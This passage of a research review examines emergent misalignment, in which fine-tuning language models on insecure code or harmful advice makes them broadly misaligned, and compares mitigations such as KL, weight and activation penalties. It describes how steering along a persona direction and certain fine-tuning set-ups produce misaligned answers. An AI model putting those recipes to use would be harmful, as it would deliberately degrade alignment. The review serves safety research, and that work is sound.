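Nadaf avoided this by using only the untouched assistant model. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflects how the prompts described the writer.

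Nadaf repeated this with twelve questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. For each domain, the four directions that best captured the differences formed a persona subspace. The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap between domains was 0.513. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5120, or 0.00078, because the activations have 5,120 dimensions. The measured overlap is 657 times that baseline.

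This number is less impressive than it looks, because random subspaces in so many dimensions barely overlap. Nadaf applied the same procedure to writing style, with contrasts such as formal and casual, and got an overlap of 0.801, about 1,000 times the baseline. For topic, the overlap was 0.455, about 580 times the baseline. A large overlap between domains is therefore not unique to personas. The better evidence that the persona is distinct is that about 82% of its shared subspace lies outside the shared subspace for style.

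To test whether the subspace affects behaviour, Nadaf added its leading direction to the activations of the unmodified model at three layers. When the added vector was 15% of the typical activation size, 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 5.6% at a size of 20%, 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Random vectors of the same sizes produced no misalignment. A model fine-tuned on bad advice reached about 28% on the same questions.

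Before any fine-tuning, the model evidently contains a direction that is sufficient to make it broadly misaligned, which is the strongest support in these measurements for a pre-existing persona. Fine-tuning may not use this direction, though, because a strong enough push can put a model into states that training would never reach. Nadaf's argument that training does use it relies on a separate experiment that projected the subspace out during fine-tuning.

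### The first training step

If the persona is the easiest way to fit the data, training might start towards it immediately. Nadaf tested this with pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to questions unrelated to the training data. The margin $M$ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The first step of the Adam optimizer moves every weight by practically the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so its effect on the margin is approximately proportional to

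$$R = \nabla M(\theta_0)\cdot u, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. A positive $R$ means that the first step makes misaligned answers relatively more probable.

The most careful comparison is between the insecure code and the same code presented as educational material. The insecure version had the higher $R$ in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference is statistically solid but amounts to only about 7% of the effect that both versions share. Dividing $R$ by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine, which makes other kinds of data comparable:

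| Data used for the first step | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code, presented as educational | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary chat with good answers | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with replies shuffled between requests | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did, and shuffled code pushed it more strongly than either. A high score therefore doesn't show that data is harmful, and Nadaf doesn't explain what causes the shared push. The weight changes of three finished misaligned models had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004, so the first step is also a poor predictor of where training ends up.

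The small first-step difference between insecure and educational code did not lead to a matching difference in behaviour. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational-code models 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf interprets the first-step difference as a sign that training responds to the intent behind the code. That may be right, but in this model the response was too weak to determine which dataset caused more misalignment.

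Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a clearer link in models that were already misaligned. They compared the gradients from 12,000 code examples with those from each model's own misaligned answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those from the misaligned answers 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model (chance is 50%). The Mistral result is useful because much of the other evidence comes from Qwen. But fine-tuning could have created the link by teaching the models to associate insecure code with malice, even if they made no such association before.

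### Stiff, not flat

Calling the persona cheap could mean that the model can take it on without much change to its ordinary outputs. Nadaf tested this by moving the weights a distance $\varepsilon$ along persona-related directions and measuring how far the output probabilities departed from the original ones on a fixed set of texts:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}.$$

An exponent $\beta$ of 2 describes an ordinary bowl, and a larger one describes a bowl with a flat bottom, where small movements barely change the loss. The exponent was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones, so there was no flat bottom. The bowl was also steeper in the persona directions, with 6.9 times the total curvature of the random ones.

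A small change to the weights along these directions therefore alters the outputs greatly. "Cheap" can only mean that the persona has a large effect for a small change in the weights, which is the word's meaning in the toy model. In that model, a penalty on changes in the output is nine times as steep along $p$ as along $q$, because $p$ has a coefficient of 3. This is mildly encouraging for prevention, since a KL penalty on suitable prompts should detect the persona.

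The directions may be steep partly because Nadaf took them from the weight changes of three finished fine-tunes. Training favours directions with a strong effect, so a harmless fine-tune might give equally steep ones. Nadaf did not test this. Nadaf also did not measure how much these weight directions overlap with the activation subspace used for injection, so treating them as the same persona is an interpretation.

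### Whether different fine-tunes share a mechanism

If a single persona causes emergent misalignment, different harmful datasets should change the same parts of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The test focused on attention heads, which carry information between tokens. It copied each head's output, one at a time, from a misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

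The next test restored the original outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned model. Misalignment fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Restoring random heads from the same layers gave rates of 34%, 55% and 43%. The three shared heads also kept much of their effect on the models' answer preferences when swapped between models, so they seem to have a similar function in each.

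These tests used only nine prompts. The medical model also wrote all the answers that defined the misaligned direction in each of the three models, which could make the models' rankings look more alike than they are. However, restoring the heads affected freely generated answers, which a bias in the rankings would not by itself explain.

Comparisons of activations give conflicting results. Nadaf found that fine-tunes on the same three kinds of advice shifted the activations in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt, however, found low cosines between their persona directions. Much of the disagreement may come from the corrections each study applied. Drake and Eberstadt's cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after their correction. For prevention, it is safer to assume that fine-tunes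 share only part of a mechanism.

### Rival accounts

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning on insecure code damages a model's general ability to simulate characters. They had four large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the variation between characters rose by 55% on average, and the consistency of each character fell by 65%. Fine-tuning on secure code left the variation almost unchanged and reduced consistency by less.

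Their most telling result is that models trained on insecure code gave answers close to the top of the scale even when they were not playing any character. The original models did not answer this way even when playing toxic characters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on a villain the model could already play. But Costa and Vicente measured behaviour without intervening on the supposed cause, so the damage could equally be a side effect of a stronger persona. Both accounts could also be true, since a model could acquire a malicious default character and become worse at playing others.

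In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) link misalignment to training a model on statements it disbelieves. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions, varying how wrong the answers were. With mathematics questions, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on mild errors to over 60% after training on the worst. They then taught the model individual false facts, using either a dataset that simply asserted the fact or one that described a coherent world in which it was true. The second dataset made the model believe the fact more fully and produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts.

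A persona account can explain some of this, because someone who knowingly states falsehoods is also a kind of character. The group found that dishonesty was among the traits that increased most. But persona measurements detected the falsehood in the data without predicting how much harm it would do. When the group projected the two datasets onto eight persona vectors before training, both scored about the same, although one caused more misalignment.

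Some of the reported effects may be artefacts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models and make them resistant to further harmful training. But the resistance depended on the length of the answers and disappeared when the lengths matched. Nadaf replies that this undermines the apparent resistance, not the misalignment itself. That seems right, but the result is still a good reason to check answer length before crediting any mitigation.

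Domingues and colleagues point out that these accounts use different data, models and training set-ups, so their results can't be tested against one another. The persona measurements have a related weakness, because Drake and Eberstadt, Nadaf and the attention-head experiment all used Qwen2.5. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, it learned the narrow task, writing about twice as much insecure code as before, but showed little sign of broad misalignment. Its broad misalignment rate was 1.7%, against 0.5% for the comparison model.

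## Experiments that vary the rank of the fine-tune and the training data

If a model takes the persona shortcut because fine-tuning gives it too little capacity to learn a dedicated skill, it should stop doing so when given more capacity. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same insecure code at four LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. They also replaced the code with other harmful datasets to see whether extra capacity helps in general.

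### The rank series

They trained the model once at each rank and sampled 800 answers to the eight standard questions:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose | Insecure-code score | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

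Broad misalignment falls with each increase in rank, and full fine-tuning averaged 0.3% over repeated runs. The total drop is much larger than the sampling error, but the differences between neighbouring ranks are less certain because a single run can be off by a percentage point or two. Rank 32, for example, gave 5.1% in this series but averaged 3.4% over several training runs.

Higher-rank models answered more questions with code, and code answers almost never count as misaligned. Counting only coherent prose answers corrects for this, and the misalignment rate still falls by four-fifths.

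The same problem is harder to rule out for full fine-tuning, which produces even more code. Drake and Eberstadt asked the fully fine-tuned version of the code-specialised Qwen model to reason before answering, which raised the share of prose from 26% to about 90%. At most 2 of 129 coherent prose answers were misaligned, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be 5%, close to the 6.6% that LoRA gives in that model. The evidence is stronger for the general-purpose model, where at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned across several learning rates and training lengths, even in a run with 429 such answers.

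If the extra capacity goes into a dedicated skill, the model should also get better at the narrow task. The insecure-code score rises unevenly with rank and reaches about 11% after full fine-tuning. However, a model fully fine-tuned on secure code scored 9.7%, so the insecure examples account for little of that 11%. The two models' code also had similar average security ratings at the end of training (32 and 37, where higher is safer), down from above 70 early on. Full fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model less about what makes the insecure examples insecure, which would keep broad misalignment low without any dedicated skill.

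Rank may also not be the only thing that matters in the series. Drake and Eberstadt use a version of LoRA whose scaling factor is

$$s = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. For a fixed $\alpha$, $s$ is eight times larger at rank 1 than at rank 64. The formula is meant to keep training comparable across ranks, but only a series that varied $\alpha$ separately could confirm that the number of directions is what counts.

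### Full fine-tuning is not LoRA with a very high rank

The activations suggest that full fine-tuning is not the end point of the series of increasing LoRA ranks, although its misalignment rate alone makes it look like one. With LoRA, the cosine between the overall movement of the activations and the persona direction fell from +0.17 at rank 1 to +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. We would expect the cosine to level off near zero, the value for a random direction. Full fine-tuning instead gave -0.10, which means the activations moved away from the persona. The cosine was negative in all four training runs, with an average of -0.07.

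Full fine-tuning on secure code gave about the same average, so the reversal seems to come from the method. Drake and Eberstadt connect it to earlier findings that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions to a weight matrix, and that low-rank LoRA learns less of a new task but preserves more of the old behaviour. They also used different learning rates for the two methods. A developer therefore can't use the LoRA series to predict what full fine-tuning will do inside a model, or expect a very high rank to reproduce it.

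### Checkpoints and truncated updates

Full fine-tuning could have strengthened the persona early in training and suppressed it later, even if the final rate of misalignment was low. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this by testing eight checkpoints from one run. Broad misalignment peaked at 0.75% (6 of 800 answers) at the earliest checkpoint, after 11 training steps. The secure-code run had 7 misaligned answers at the same point. Only 159 of those 800 answers were code, so a shortage of prose answers can't explain the low rate.

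They also examined the final weight change. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and truncation keeps only the $R$ largest:

$$\Delta W_R = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the size of a piece, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input directions. If small later changes had covered up a strengthened persona, removing them should have exposed it. But the truncated change pointed away from the persona at every $R$ tested, with a cosine of -0.12 for the largest piece alone and -0.08 for the full change. LoRA at rank 32 had a cosine of +0.14 on the same test.

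The checkpoints are better evidence than the truncation test, because truncation sorts the pieces by size and not by when training added them. The group also ran the truncated models to test their behaviour, but this was inconclusive too, because misalignment rose to at most 1.5% and rose just as much after training on secure code. Still, neither test showed signs of a hidden persona phase.

### Harmful advice defeats the extra capacity

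Full fine-tuning gave no such protection when the training data contained bad medical advice:

| Data for full fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, base model | Misaligned answers, assistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 21.3% | 22.1% |

Misalignment rose steadily as Drake and Eberstadt restored more pieces of the truncated weight change, and it levelled off near the rate seen with the whole change. The misalignment from medical data is therefore spread over many directions, unlike the misalignment that a rank-1 adapter can produce when trained on insecure code.

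An obvious explanation is that medical advice is more openly harmful than insecure code. To test it, Drake and Eberstadt rated how explicit the harm was in each of four datasets:

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

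Among the three advice datasets, misalignment was lower when the harm was more explicit. Each figure comes from a single training seed, but Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-4o, where subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may arise because their judge classes absurd answers as incoherent, and training on obviously wrong advice produced more absurd answers.

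Wang and colleagues also measured how much bad data in each subject it takes to cause misalignment, by varying the share of wrong examples in a dataset of 6,000. Health advice caused mild misalignment when 25% of the examples were wrong, while code needed 75%. Bad advice evidently causes misalignment more readily than bad code in GPT-4o as well, and explicitness doesn't explain why.

### The two-route account

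The account of distance and capacity that Drake and Eberstadt propose amounts to two routes to broad misalignment: through the persona when a distant task meets a low rank, and directly when the task is close, at any capacity. Only a distant task combined with high capacity should be safe:

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (distant) | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice (close) | Predicted to be high, not run | 22% |

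Other groups have since run experiments like the missing one on different models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that rank-32 LoRA on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, risky financial advice misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at both rank 1 and rank 32. The prediction was right but easy to make, since any explanation of why bad advice misaligns a fully fine-tuned model would lead us to expect the same from LoRA.

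It is harder to show that distance from the persona explains the differences between the rows. Measuring that distance directly barely distinguishes them, since the 95% interval for the difference between medical advice and code runs from 0.0002 to 0.036. Drake and Eberstadt treat the slope of the training loss as a better guide, but they measure it after training. The financial and sports datasets have no harmless counterparts, so their distances have not been measured.

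The contrast between code and advice has at least two simpler explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of code to how they generated their datasets, not to anything inherent in code. They used the same procedure for all their advice datasets but a different one for their code dataset.

The other explanation is that advice resembles the test questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers to one kind of request at a time. Each kind paired one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject, and it also spread strongly between advice and tutoring. The group saw the same pattern in an artificial dataset where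 they controlled how similar the tasks were.

Most of the eight standard questions ask for advice or an opinion, and none asks for code. A model trained on bad medical advice may therefore score worse than one trained on code partly because the questions resemble its training task. This explanation depends on how far the training data is from the test rather than from a persona, so it would predict different results on a test made up of other tasks.

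### Results that fit the account poorly

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank series on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. If the limited capacity of a low-rank fine-tune were enough to make a model adopt the persona, these models should have adopted it too. They answer that the persona doesn't lower the loss on insecure code at 7 billion parameters, so it offers no shortcut. This is consistent with their measurements, but their account now also requires that the persona lower the loss, and it is unknown why that should begin somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

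Low rank is also far from sufficient to cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, always at rank 32. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs.

The timing in those experiments also fits poorly with the idea that the persona is a shortcut. In the toy model, the persona and the dedicated skill grow together from the first step, but in the code runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the narrow task before misalignment became detectable. Misalignment in those runs looks more like a side effect of further training than an easy way to learn the task.

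However, "detectable" here means statistically significant, so the persona could have started growing earlier. Wang and colleagues give some reason to suspect this, since their toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment rate was still zero. With medical advice, misalignment became detectable after the models had learned about 39% of the task, as we would expect if that task is closer to broad misalignment.

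Askin and colleagues offer indirect evidence against the capacity half of the account. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two valid ways of answering, and labelled one way "aligned" and the other "misaligned". When they fine-tuned the model on misaligned answers in one subject, those answers spread less to other subjects if the task was harder. If harder tasks pushed a model towards general solutions, the misaligned answers should have spread more. But the study used only six tasks, "harder" meant that the model had learned the task less well before fine-tuning, and nothing in the dataset corresponds to a malicious character.

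### The GPT-4o counterexample

The most serious difficulty is that GPT-4o becomes misaligned on insecure code under full fine-tuning, the combination that protected the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wang and colleagues produced the effect this way. Costa and Vicente found it in two OpenAI models, using the company's fine-tuning service, which they describe as updating all the weights. They report average alignment scores out of 100:

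| Model | Method | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Full fine-tuning | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | Full fine-tuning | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | LoRA, rank 32 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | LoRA, rank 32 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

GPT-4.1 scored 52 points lower than its secure-code control, a larger drop than either Qwen model had with LoRA. The table can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method, because it doesn't show the same model under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the Qwen models also became much less coherent. But full fine-tuning clearly did not prevent misalignment in the OpenAI models.

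There is only limited support for Drake and Eberstadt's suggestion that the distance is shorter for code in GPT-4o. The finding that GPT-4o needs more bad code than bad health advice to become misaligned fits the order they propose, but it doesn't show which side of the boundary code should fall on.

Qwen3-235B, a large open model that becomes misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA, could provide a test. Researchers could measure its distance before training, predict the effect of full fine-tuning, and then run the full fine-tune to check the prediction.

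### Independent evidence on rank

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the insecure-code rank series. The nearest parallel is the cat-preference experiment by Feng and colleagues. They also found a stronger effect at low rank, but they studied a harmless trait and used lists of numbers as data.

Experiments on harmful advice can't settle the matter, because the account predicts misalignment there at any rank. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters reached 40% misalignment while remaining 99% coherent. That study included adapters of ranks as low as 1. *An Emergent Mirage* compares two ranks but doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because other settings changed too. The rank-1 version used a single adapter, a scaling constant of 256 and twice the learning rate, while the rank-32 version used adapters throughout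 the model and a scaling constant of 64.

### The cost of more capacity

Adding capacity takes a lot of memory, even when it works as a mitigation. Full fine-tuning with Adam commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, so Drake and Eberstadt had to use eight 80-gigabyte processors. Full fine-tuning may also produce a worse model. In one of their full fine-tunes on insecure code, only 59% of answers to the eight questions were coherent, compared with 92% for LoRA at rank 32.

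Going from rank 32 to rank 64 only doubles a small number of trained weights, so Drake and Eberstadt seem too pessimistic in considering higher ranks almost certainly impractical for the largest models too. The better reason not to rely on a higher rank is that the evidence for its benefit comes from one series in one model, which still gave 1.3% misaligned answers at rank 64. A developer would also need to know that the harmful data were of the distant kind, and someone who knew that much could remove the harmful examples instead.

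## Experiments that hold the model close to its original weights or behaviour

A developer who can't add capacity or identify the harmful examples can still limit how far fine-tuning moves the model. This should help because the original model was aligned. The developer can keep the weights, activations or outputs close to the original model's, and the results depend heavily on which of these they choose and which prompts they use.

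### A penalty on the weights

Drake and Eberstadt added an L2-SP penalty to the full fine-tuning of their 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. They trained the model once at each strength and sampled 800 answers:

| $\lambda$ | Misaligned share of all answers | Insecure-code score | Coherent answers |
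|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Without the penalty, the model gave one misaligned answer in 800, so there was no broad misalignment to prevent, and the low rates with the penalty are not evidence that it prevents misalignment. The penalty stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and even the weakest setting removed almost all of the insecure-code score.

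Drake and Eberstadt ran the sweep to test whether full fine-tuning avoids the persona because it makes large changes to the weights. If so, smaller changes should have brought the persona back, but they did not. The rise from one misaligned answer to nine is probably not a sign of the persona, since the secure-code run gave seven at its earliest checkpoint. A lightly trained model seems to produce a few such answers whatever data it is trained on.

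Nobody appears to have tested a weight penalty in a run that does produce broad misalignment. The closest test is the weight decay used in many LoRA experiments, which shrinks the added matrices and so pulls the model towards its original weights. Kaczér and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and still saw misalignment rates of up to 26% on their smaller model. But at their learning rate, each step shrinks the matrices by one part in a million, or about 0.03% over the whole run, which is far too little to test the penalty. We therefore still don't know whether a weight penalty reduces the persona and the narrow task in the same proportion, as the toy model predicts. An L2-SP sweep on bad medical advice could settle this if it reported the rates of both broad misalignment and narrow-task behaviour at every penalty strength.

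### A common test for the other methods

Kaczér and colleagues compared several other defences under the same conditions. They had in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models but doesn't know what each customer intends. Such a company must apply its defence to everyone, so the defence must not degrade the models of customers with harmless data.

The experiments used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 32. The four harmful datasets contained insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 training examples each. To test whether each model had learned the narrow task, the judge used for the unrelated questions also scored its answers to 30 held-out questions from the training domain. The aim was for a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, to keep giving it when asked about medicine, because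 a method that prevented all learning would otherwise look perfect.

Three harmless tasks tested learning more directly:

- The model had to simplify arithmetic expressions after the operators had changed their meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication.
- It had to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.
- A 3-billion-parameter model had to solve mathematical word problems, with reinforcement learning instead of example answers.

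Kaczér and colleagues chose the strength of each defence from a sweep on the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of their results come from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

### A penalty on the activations

LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop fine-tuned models from forgetting concepts, penalizes changes in the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2.$$

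The vector $h_\theta$ is the concatenation of the trained model's activations at every fifth layer and every token, and $h_{\theta_0}$ is the corresponding vector for the original model.

The LDIFS penalty had almost no effect. After training on bad medical advice, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20.21% of the time with LDIFS and 19.75% without it. On the other three datasets, LDIFS changed the rate by less than two percentage points, raising it on one and lowering it on two.

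The LDIFS result is weak evidence against activation penalties in general, because the penalty did not affect the narrow task either. The model gave misaligned medical answers 51.3% of the time with the penalty and 51.7% without it. Kaczér and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 and saw little change. A penalty that held the activations in place should have made the task harder to learn, so this one was probably too weak. Only a sweep to higher strengths could show whether a stronger penalty would first reduce the broad misalignment or the learning of the narrow task. A penalty can also be more selective, like the one in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which acts only when training pushes chosen features beyond their original level in the misaligned direction.

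### A penalty on the outputs

The KL penalty was much more effective. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training examples themselves, and at their chosen strength of 0.1 it cut the misalignment rate of the medical model to 1.58%. The full sweep for that model shows the cost, with all rates as shares of all answers:

| $\lambda$ | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, medical questions |
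|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 26.9% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

At $\lambda = 0.03$, broad misalignment has halved but the rate of bad medical answers hasn't fallen. At first sight this is better than the toy model predicts, because there a KL penalty on the training prompts weakens the persona only to the extent that it worsens the fit.

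The last column explains part of the discrepancy. The share of medical answers that were both coherent and acceptable was 16% without the penalty, 28% at $\lambda = 0.03$ and 61% at $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty had therefore begun to undo the narrow training well before the misaligned share started to fall. That share did not fall sooner because some answers that had been incoherent became coherent enough to count as misaligned.

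The alignment cut-off of 30 may explain more of it. If fine-tuning lowers the scores of answers to unrelated questions less than those of answers to medical ones, then shrinking both drops by the same proportion would bring the unrelated answers above 30 first. Average scores would test the toy model's prediction better than the shares of answers below 30.

On the other datasets, the drawback is clear without any such correction. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of misaligned answers in the training domain fell from 52% to 26% for code, from 23% to 9% for legal advice and from 17% to 7% for security advice. The larger model showed the same pattern.

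The KL penalty kept the model from learning one harmless task but not another. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three versions of redefined arithmetic. With the penalty it solved at most 1%, no better than before training. On the Faroese questions, the model scored zero before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

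The difference probably depends on how low a probability the original model gave the right answer. Under redefined arithmetic, the original model gives almost all its probability to an answer that is now wrong, and the KL penalty strongly discourages moving away from it. The Faroese answers are phrases from the passage, so the original model may well have given them a fair probability. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks resemble the arithmetic. With reinforcement learning on the word problems, accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 and 61.3% at a strength of 1, which is below the model's 66.3% before training.

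*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a student model that picks up malicious responses from a teacher's outputs. As the KL penalty grew, the misaligned rate fell from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the student's task fell from 99.9% to 87.6%. Penalising drift along a single monitored direction, while tolerating small fluctuations, cut the misaligned rate to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. That rate varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 5.3 points), so it is unclear which method suppressed misalignment more.

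### Moving the penalty to other prompts

According to the toy model, a KL penalty should cost the narrow task nothing if the developer computes it on unrelated prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{anchor}}).$$

The anchor data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{anchor}}$ are examples on which the model should go on behaving as before.

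*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared this penalty with six other methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as the anchor data. Every method showed a trade-off between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere, but the KL penalty and direct preference optimization came closest to avoiding it. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompt. Longer training further improved the KL penalty's results. We would expect this from the toy model, because a solution with no conflict exists but takes time to reach.

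Simply mixing the same 300 examples into the training data did not help, and in this set-up it made the model slightly less aligned. This is puzzling, because the two methods are closely related. If the original model $\theta_0$ writes the anchor answers itself, the expected loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta_0}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\theta_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(\theta_0 \,\|\, \theta),$$

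where $H(\theta_0)$, the entropy of the original model's answers, does not depend on the trained weights. Training on such answers therefore amounts to a KL penalty estimated from samples.

Two differences may explain the gap. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while a written answer contains only one token at each position. A model can therefore memorize 300 answers without preserving the behaviour that produced them. If the model didn't generate the answers itself, training on them also pulls it towards the style of whoever wrote them.

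Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the KL penalty in *Inoculation Adapters*. They used nine set-ups in which the training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait, and both can spread to other prompts. In one, the data were French translations of harmful advice on extreme sports, and the aim was a model that answers everything in French without becoming misaligned. A KL penalty on neutral chat did worst overall among the four established methods they tested, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each set-up.

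They argue that experiments like those on medical advice make the KL penalty look better than it is, because the wanted behaviour there is narrow and anything that limits generalisation looks good. In the French example, the original model was neither malicious nor French-speaking on ordinary English prompts, so penalising departures from it discourages both traits. The confidence intervals in their comparison are wide, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact ranking. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts suits developers who want a change to stay within one task, but not those who want it to apply everywhere.

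### Adding data that makes the persona costly

Interleaving means mixing ordinary examples with good answers into the harmful training data. Kaczér and colleagues took these examples from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of mostly synthetic instructions, and added between 1% and 50% to each harmful dataset.

They also tried to pick the examples that a misaligned model would find hardest. For each candidate $d$, they computed the loss per token $\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d)$ of an aligned model and the average loss $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d)$ of several deliberately misaligned ones, and ranked the candidates by

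$$s_d = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}.$$

This is a perplexity gap, since perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on some answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the answer scores about 0.5. The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops short answers from ranking first just because the aligned model's loss on them is tiny. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test, so the selection could not use knowledge of that dataset's particular harm.

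Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Adding these refusals made the fine-tuned models less coherent on ordinary questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered out answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

The following averages over the four harmful datasets come from their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 5% added data for interleaving:

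| Method | Reduction in broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| LDIFS | 2% | 101% |
| KL penalty on training examples | 92% | 49% |
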